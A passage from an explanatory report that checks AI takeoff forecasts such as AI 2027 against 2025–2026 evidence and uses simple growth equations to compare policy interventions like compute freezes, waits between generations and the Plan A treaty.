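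| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% depends on how the graders averaged these results. Because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, the graders averaged within each category first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Across all 15 predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. The graders preferred the lower figures because most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of compute, rather than the amount itself.

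Some of the individual scores are also ambiguous. The time horizon had grown at 104% of the pace on a central path from the 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the mislabelled graph that titotal criticised. AI's speedup of software research scored 17%. One of the graders explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they now thought AI had helped much less in early 2025 than they had assumed. Their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their old estimate for the beginning, so the score could be low even if AI had become steadily more helpful throughout 2025.

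By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, and used 75% for its calculations. The graders had dropped some older predictions, including mid-2025 benchmark forecasts that had turned out too high, so the estimate doesn't show that AI had caught up with the forecasts.

The August calculation converts the pace into a date by stretching the scenario's calendar. The scenario reached full coding automation at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, 21 months becomes 28, which gives the summer of 2027. At 65%, the same method gives the end of 2027. But when the project made the 65% calculation, it also allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, which moved the date to mid-2028. The August calculation makes no such allowance, so its date may be too early even if the 75% figure is right.

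The same stretching lengthens the scenario's one-year takeoff to about a year and a half, or two years with the allowance for slower growth. Kokotajlo's own median was still about one year. He had good reason not to adopt the stretched figure, because nothing in 2025 tested how fast AI improves once it does all the coding.

Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 were roughly right. For example, coding agents became useful but unreliable, and AI companies found ways to use them anyway. But some of these predictions were already true when the scenario was published. The scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap between the top American companies was at most about two months. It also predicted that the Chinese government would be consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026. The graders doubt this happened, because they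 think they would have heard about it.

The authors graded themselves, though they published a spreadsheet that others can check. Their mistakes resembled those of respondents to a separate forecasting survey, who predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 (the actual score was 81%) and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that overshooting is little reason for forecasters as a group to change their views. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks, so results like these could still matter for individual forecasters.

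### Has AI sped up its own development?

The feedback loop predicts more than fast progress. It predicts that progress will get faster as AI does more of the research.

Epoch AI's index of capabilities shows one acceleration. In April 2024, growth in its top score sped up by about 90%, to about 15 points a year, and the rate has hardly changed since. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. In the AI Futures Model, every tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same number of points, so a straight line on the index means steady exponential growth in effective compute.

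AI was doing little research in early 2024, so the feedback loop probably didn't cause the acceleration. Kokotajlo attributes it to companies using much more compute for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. Companies can't keep increasing its share of training compute once it makes up most of the total, so in December 2025 he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The index has so far kept rising in a straight line, which is consistent with the gains from reinforcement learning lasting longer than he expected, but also with those gains fading while AI's help with research grows.

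In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The AI Futures Model wouldn't predict such an acceleration yet. In its equation for experiments, with the made-up weight of 0.6 on compute from the earlier worked example, making coding four times as productive speeds up research by only about 30% if nothing else changes. Coding would have to become more than 40 times as productive to double the speed of research without more chips or better research taste. Even *AI 2027*, which forecast faster progress, had AI speeding up software research by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026.

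Other measurements from laboratories suggest that AI's help is growing quickly, but they are hard to compare. In Anthropic's surveys, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months, though the first figure is a median for 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Anthropic staff's estimates of the speedup from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. Kokotajlo allowed for some of these problems by using a longer doubling time than the surveys implied. The 26% of research that Claude "leads" is not a measure of speed.

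There is now some early evidence about research taste, which matters more for takeoff. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on tasks whose outcomes people can verify. If this holds up, it supports a faster estimate of one important parameter. It doesn't show that better taste speeds up research as the model assumes, and taste may be hardest to automate where nobody can quickly verify the outcome.

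### Where METR's tasks run out

METR's time horizon used to be the best test of the forecasts, because the forecasting models predicted it directly and METR measured it for each new AI system. METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve of the system's success rate against task length and finding the length at which the curve crosses a given rate, such as 50%.

This works well when the AI succeeds at many short tasks and fails at many long ones. Once it completes most of the long tasks too, a few results on the longest ones largely determine where the curve crosses 50%, and the crossing may lie beyond the longest task in the set. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

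METR could build longer tasks, but each would take more time to write, and METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on it. Kokotajlo noted two further problems in December. The people who attempted the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, so a long task may be harder than its length suggests. The curve-fitting can also produce odd results, such as a shorter time horizon for an AI system that has improved on some tasks.

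The forecasts now extend well beyond what METR can measure. For an AI that develops at the speed in *AI 2027*, a central path in the 2025 model gives an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. A similar path in the AI Futures Model gives about a working year. These differ by a factor of about 17, but both are so far above 16 hours that METR's current tasks couldn't show which was more accurate. The tasks also couldn't show whether the horizon was heading for infinity or doubling at a steady rate, a problem Kokotajlo feared would arise by 2027.

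METR's measure was running out of range, so the project now prefers coding uplift, which has no built-in ceiling of this kind and should stay useful for longer. But uplift is measured less precisely. METR can run the same tasks on every system, while good measurements of uplift require controlled trials, which are rare.

### What a correct date would be evidence for

If the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2028, as Kokotajlo's April median has it, both the AI Futures Model and his three-number calculation would deserve some credit. The calculation has no feedback loop and simply extends coding uplift for 21 months from August 2026, to about May 2028. The agreement between methods reassured Kokotajlo, but it also means that a correct date couldn't show which method reached it for the right reason.

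Cruder forecasts might also do well. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, based on estimates of how much computation the brain performs. If he is right, he will have made one of the field's best forecasts without describing how AI research speeds up, much as the St Albans table predicted high water without explaining the tides. Hans Moravec used a similar method to predict 2010, then changed his date to 2040, so the method's apparent success would also depend on which forecasts people remembered.

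A change in the trend in coding uplift would be more informative than a date. In the AI Futures Model, coding uplift grows exponentially for a while, then faster as the Automated Coder approaches. Observing that change still wouldn't isolate the effect of the feedback loop, because the model's curve for automating coding produces some of the acceleration by itself. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know both how fast algorithms were improving and how much AI was helping programmers.

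Even if the Automated Coder arrives on the predicted date, the equations for research taste and for the final stage would remain almost untested. Kokotajlo said in December that he didn't expect much evidence about takeoff speeds within a year. The first direct test would be how fast algorithmic efficiency grows in the months after the Automated Coder arrives. Modellers could publish their predictions for those months now, but if takeoff lasts one year, as in Kokotajlo's median, collecting six months of data would take half of that time.

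## Using a takeoff model to choose an intervention

The forecasts in the last section mostly describe what happens if AI companies continue as fast as they can. A government considering a limit on chips needs to know how the future with the limit would differ from the future without it. As with the ban on using AI in AI research, a good forecast isn't enough to determine this, because an intervention can separate variables that have always changed together.

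Companies have bought more training compute and improved their algorithms every year, but a limit on compute would hold back its growth while algorithms kept improving.

### Freezing compute or freezing algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues compare two equations for capability, A × T and min(A, T) × T, and the effect of such a limit depends on which is right. Suppose A is 50 and T is 100 today, in made-up units, so that capability is 5,000 under both equations. Suppose also that A and T will each grow eightfold if nobody intervenes.

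| Policy | A at the end | T at the end | Capability if it is A × T | Capability if it is the smaller of A and T, times T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 400 | 800 | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| Freeze algorithms | 50 | 800 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Freeze training compute | 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

The equations give different results only in the last row, where A doubles three times while T stays at 100. All three doublings affect the result under the first equation, but only the first doubling does under the second, because A has reached T by then.

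The choice of policy also depends on the equation. If capability is A × T, the two freezes work equally well, so a government might as well pick the one that is easier to enforce. If the second equation is right, freezing compute leaves capability a quarter as high as freezing algorithms does.

The best evidence on this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025). An earlier estimate was that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed individual improvements from small models and measured the loss in efficiency. These improvements and others described in the literature accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, which today's language models use. A transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute,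 so experiments on small models had missed most of it.

This suggests that a limit on compute would hold AI back more than the first equation implies. But it doesn't show that the second equation is right, because many of the other improvements Gundlach's team tested helped about equally at different scales. If future improvements are mostly like those, A × T may be a decent guide.

### If compute slows down

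Compute growth is more likely to slow than to stop. Local opposition alone led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate the effect of a slowdown.

METR's time horizon and the compute behind AI both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. The takeoff model is based on this observation and on two assumptions, that the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that companies improve their algorithms by spending more compute on research. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

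In a model like this, slowing compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. Suppose compute triples every year and, as a result, algorithmic efficiency triples too, so effective compute grows ninefold a year. If compute growth falls to 1.7-fold a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress eventually falls to 1.7-fold as well, and effective compute grows threefold a year. Someone who expected algorithms to keep improving at the old rate would have predicted about fivefold.

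Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's projections of its own compute and found that AI would reach an 80% time horizon of one month about seven years later than if the trend simply continued. That is a big delay, and a government could reasonably use the estimate as a rough guide while people still do most of the research.

However, it is a poor guide to takeoff because the model excludes an explosion driven by software alone. If AI labour can replace experimental compute, a limit on chips would become much less effective when governments most wanted it to work. The main evidence on whether it can is a pair of contradictory estimates from Whitfill and Wu.

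### What each intervention acts on

The table lists the main kinds of intervention and the part of the equations that each one changes.

| Intervention | What it changes | Support for that part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limit training compute | T, in the equation for capability | Strong evidence that T matters, little on how algorithms would adapt |
| Limit compute for experiments and AI researchers | K, and the compute term in the equation for research | Contradictory estimates of how far labour can replace compute |
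| Restrict AI's part in research | The link from A to research labour | Surveys and a few trials |
| Require a wait between AI generations | Generation time | Delays clearly exist, but outsiders mostly guess their length |
| Pause at a threshold | A, T or both, once capability reaches a set level | Depends on whether the test tracks the danger |

A government that limits compute has to decide which kind to limit. If it limits large training runs, companies could use those chips to run more AI researchers instead, so a limit on T could raise K.

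A limit on compute also has no effect if it is set too high. Burtsev simulates a world in which physical infrastructure restricts which AI systems people can run. When the available compute was eight times what human-level AI needed, the restriction had no effect. At twice the requirement, it lengthened the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, and at three quarters, it delayed both human-level AI and superintelligence. Whoever sets the limit therefore needs to know roughly how much compute human-level AI requires. One revision of Davidson's model cut that estimate by a factor of 5,000. If the revised estimate is right, a limit based on the original would have been far too loose.

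### Changing the pace or the feedback

Burtsev distinguishes between changing the pace of AI research and changing the feedback. This distinction matters in the small growth equation from earlier, where the growth exponent p is 1.2 and the made-up constant K is 0.6. One policy halves K. Another leaves K alone but weakens the link between better algorithms and extra research labour, which lowers p to 0.8.

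| Policy | A reaches 10 after | A reaches 1,000 after | A reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 years | 6.2 years | 8.3 years |
| Halve K | 5.0 years | 10.1 years | 13.5 years |
| Lower p to 0.8 | 4.9 years | 24.8 years | never |

Halving K only delays the explosion, because it makes every stage take about 1.6 times as long. Lowering p prevents the explosion, and it delays A reaching 1,000 by almost 15 years more than halving K does. An official who compared the policies after five years would still conclude that they worked equally well.

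For p to fall by 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency would have to bring only about 0.43% more research labour, instead of 1%. Burtsev uses the term "operational closure" for the fraction of AI's potential contribution that reaches the next system after evaluation, training and deployment. Requiring people to review all AI research before a company uses it could lower that fraction. Nobody knows how much review would lower p by 0.4, because nobody has measured p well.

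In Burtsev's simulations, the strength of the feedback affects the length of takeoff more than its starting date. Halving the feedback in one scenario delayed human-level AI from 8.4 years to 12.9, but lengthened the time between human-level AI and superintelligence from 2.7 years to 11.8. These figures are only illustrative, because Burtsev chose the parameters to produce different kinds of behaviour and says that no direct measurements of them exist yet.

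The distinction between pace and feedback is also less clear in practice. Extra compute sets the pace in the basic model, but Burtsev acknowledges that it could strengthen the feedback too, for example by shortening development cycles. A limit on chips might then have a larger effect than the second row of the table implies.

### A gauge that would fail as a control

Monitoring could show how strong the feedback is, though it doesn't change the equations by itself. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating this from research budgets. A company that wants the most research for its money spends on each input in proportion to how strongly research responds to it. If it spends 40% of its budget on running AI systems, 1% more AI labour should raise research effort by about 0.4%.

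They multiply AI's share of the research budget by γ (gamma), which measures how much extra AI labour a gain in capability is worth. They calculated earlier that the loop sustains itself if this product is above about 0.15. Older estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. If γ is 0.3, AI's share must exceed about half. If γ is 0.15, it must be slightly more than the whole budget, which is impossible. If algorithms are improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, the required share falls to between a quarter and a half, depending on γ.

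That range is too wide to use as an alarm, and it depends on a γ that combines two studies with different tasks and different generations of AI. Still, companies know what they spend, so they could report the share without running any experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on this share.

A government cap on the share, at say 20%, would probably be a disappointing way to weaken the feedback. It would slow research by reducing the amount of AI labour, but each gain in capability could be worth just as much to companies' research as before, so the feedback might be as strong as ever. The cap would also make budgets an unreliable measure of the feedback, because the share indicates its strength only when companies can spend as much on AI as they want.

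### Making each trip around the loop longer

Ord mentions several restrictions that laws or companies might place on recursive self-improvement, including limits on how much capability may rise in a month and pauses at certain capability levels. His analysis applies most directly to a mandatory wait between generations. Growth can't be singular if every cycle of self-improvement takes at least some fixed amount of time, so a wait that nobody could shorten would rule out singular growth whatever the other equations are.

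Adding 14 days to every trip wouldn't rule out very fast growth. In the earlier example, each trip raised A by 20%, and A grew about ninefold a year once trips had shrunk to a month. With the extra 14 days, A would still grow about 4.5-fold a year.

Ord would like laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which AI learns from tasks with checkable answers. A regulator needs these numbers to know what a 14-day wait would achieve, since it would hardly matter if each generation still took a year. The regulator would also need to know about the shorter loops, because a wait before each new pretraining run wouldn't stop a company from improving scaffolds or the later stages of training in the meantime.

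Even with these reports, she might not be able to tell whether an explosion had begun, because measurements of AI capability are so rough.

A monthly speed limit on capability avoids some of these problems because it applies to the result. A regulator doesn't have to know why capability is rising to see that it is rising too fast. But she would need a model of the causes to decide what the company should stop doing. She would also need a test on which a ten-point gain means the same thing from one month to the next.

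### When people respond to the rule

The calculations so far hold people's behaviour fixed. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that governments can't make this assumption when they consider a new policy. The statistical relationships in their models describe how people acted under the old policies, and people may act differently under new ones.

For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might raise inflation to create jobs. But once workers and firms came to expect higher prices, they would allow for them in setting wages, and the relationship would break down. Economists call this objection the Lucas critique.

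It applies to the 14-day wait, because a company could use the two extra weeks per trip to prepare more improvements for the next system. If each trip then raised A by 30% instead of 20%, growth would return to almost ninefold a year, and the wait would have achieved very little.

This also applies to Gundlach's evidence, which comes from years when companies expected ever more compute. Under a permanent limit on compute, companies might look for algorithms that suit small training runs, as Cunningham and colleagues say academic laboratories already do to some extent. The second equation may describe how companies behave when their budgets are growing, and a freeze could change that behavior.

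Setting a threshold can change how companies behave. If they know that a certain test score triggers a pause, they have a reason to buy as many chips as possible before reaching it, or to make sure that their best system scores just below it.

Forecasts can change behaviour even without a rule. In a passage that titotal quotes, the AI Futures Project reports that almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks, and that its staff gave talks at OpenAI, among other places. So some of the people whose progress the model predicts have heard the prediction. They may hurry if they conclude that a rival could have an Automated Coder in two years, and politicians who conclude the same may intervene, but the model's equations include neither response.

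The project's August 2026 forecasts partly avoid this difficulty by assuming that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The effect of an intervention is then the difference from this baseline. But companies have begun to depart from the baseline. Anthropic has said that it will delay training its next model by at least six weeks. If its rivals wait too, this might set the frontier back by about six weeks. If they don't, the delay could use up most of Anthropic's lead if it is two months ahead, or put it further behind if it is already behind, and hardly slow the frontier at all. To predict which will happen, we would need to model the companies as well as the research.

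### Plan A

The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040*, a scenario whose main characters are governments and companies, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this course of action Plan A and describes it as plausible enough to aim for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario, has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

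hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the steps. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint regulation, which requires leading companies to publish their algorithms and give access to their models. The countries also keep the ability to destroy each other's compute, so that they can reverse AI progress if necessary.

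The forecasting model supplies the 2030 date and the reason for alarm, which is that software could improve explosively once AI does the research. The plan also depends on assumptions from outside the model about whether governments can verify what happens in data centres and whether they will keep their word.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises an objection that does follow from the equations. The deal pauses software progress from about 2030, but compute keeps growing, roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought agrees that the extra compute could help make AI safer, but if the deal broke down, that compute would make the intelligence explosion much faster.

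In Jones's equation, if λ is 0.7, as in the earlier example, a hundredfold increase in K makes research about 25 times as fast. A year of progress at the 2030 rate would then take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. The 14-hour figure is hard to believe, because companies still have to train each new system. If λ is 0.35, the same progress would take about ten weeks in 2033 and two weeks in 2040. The equation supports the objection at either value, but the size of the problem depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows well.

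In the first table in this section, capability still rose from 5,000 to 40,000 with algorithms frozen at 50, because companies kept using more compute for training. This suggests that a pause in software progress has to include limits on training runs, or capability will keep rising during it.

Compulsory publication could make a breakdown even faster, because rules that let governments see what companies are doing also let companies learn from each other. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories share improvements freely. None of them could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they get from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three laboratories that mostly keep their improvements to themselves take 6.1 years, even though they put in more effort. The parameters are again made up, but the mechanism is plausible.

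A government more worried about the treaty breaking down could halt production of advanced chips, which would leave less compute for an intelligence explosion. But a secret project with a hidden stock of chips would then have a bigger advantage. Choosing between these plans requires estimates of how likely the treaty is to break down and how likely a secret project is, and a takeoff model provides neither. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement also thought the scenario had overlooked a likely political outcome, an American government takeover of the AI companies.

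### Acting on a model that may be wrong

titotal objects most strongly to people who take "shoddy toy models" seriously enough to base life decisions on them. Physicists, in titotal's experience, want a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a good match with data before anyone acts on it, and the *AI 2027* model had neither. titotal recommends plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI, and warns against actions that could "blow up in your face" if the forecast is badly wrong.

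Defenders of these forecasts reasonably reply that someone who keeps her job and savings plan because takeoff models are unreliable is also relying on a model, probably one in which the next 20 years resemble the last 20. Nobody has validated that model either. Waiting for better evidence is risky too, because if takeoff is close, the evidence may arrive too late to use.

They add that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If a student leaves university to work on AI safety and then finds that takeoff is decades away, they have lost a few years and can go back. A government that has prepared nothing when takeoff starts may not get another chance.

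This reply works well for minor actions that people can reverse, but it gets weaker as actions become more disruptive. If officials impose drastic limits in expectation of a takeoff that doesn't come, people may ignore their next warning. The reply also helps little in choosing between interventions. A government that has decided to act still has to choose between limiting compute and restricting automated research, and a flawed model could lead it to the wrong one.

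### Policies that work under several models

Robust decision-making is a method for choosing policies when people can't agree on a model. In 1993, Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation distinguished between building one model to stand in for the real system and using many models to explore what might be true. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes built the method on the second approach. Analysts test each policy in many plausible futures, look for the ones in which it fails, and revise it. They want a policy that does acceptably in most of these futures, even if another policy would do better in the most likely one.

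*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's GO-Science, does something similar on a smaller scale. It combines six critical uncertainties into five contrasting stories about the future of AI to help policymakers plan. Five stories are easier to discuss than thousands of simulations, but they cover far fewer combinations.

A government can sometimes choose an intervention without knowing which equation is right. In the first table of this section, freezing compute left capability at 40,000 under one equation and 10,000 under the other, while freezing algorithms left it at 40,000 under both. If the two freezes cost the same and the aim is to keep capability low, the government can choose to freeze compute.

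The answer changes if companies use the spare chips to run AI researchers. Suppose this raises A to 3,200 instead of 400.

| Policy | Capability if it is A × T | Capability if it is the smaller of A and T, times T |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze training compute | 320,000 | 10,000 |
| Freeze algorithms | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Freeze both | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If the first equation is right, freezing training compute now doesn't change the capability eventually reached. If the danger begins at a capability of 50,000, freezing algorithms is the sensible choice, because it keeps capability below that level under both equations and still allows some progress.

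If the danger begins at 20,000, freezing algorithms fails under both equations, while freezing compute works under one and fails badly under the other. Only freezing both is safe in every case, but that gives up all progress. A government unwilling to do that has to judge which equation is more likely, which it hoped to avoid.

Timing causes the same problem. If takeoff is two years away, a government might do best to give emergency powers to an existing agency. If it is 20 years away, the government could train specialists and build a better agency. A compromise that takes ten years would come too late to help in the first case and be worse than necessary in the second.

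The method also depends on which models analysts include. Ten thousand runs of Jones's equation still count as one model. But if analysts include every scenario anyone can imagine, such as one in which any limit on chips starts a war, no policy will pass the test.

Lempert and his co-authors therefore prefer policies that change as evidence comes in. A government could begin by requiring reports of generation times, and impose a wait only if the times fell sharply. This would be pragmatic understanding in Lenhard's sense. But a short takeoff could begin and end between two reports, so the wait would have to start automatically at an earlier sign, such as generation times falling from a year to four months. Officials would need a takeoff model to choose that sign.
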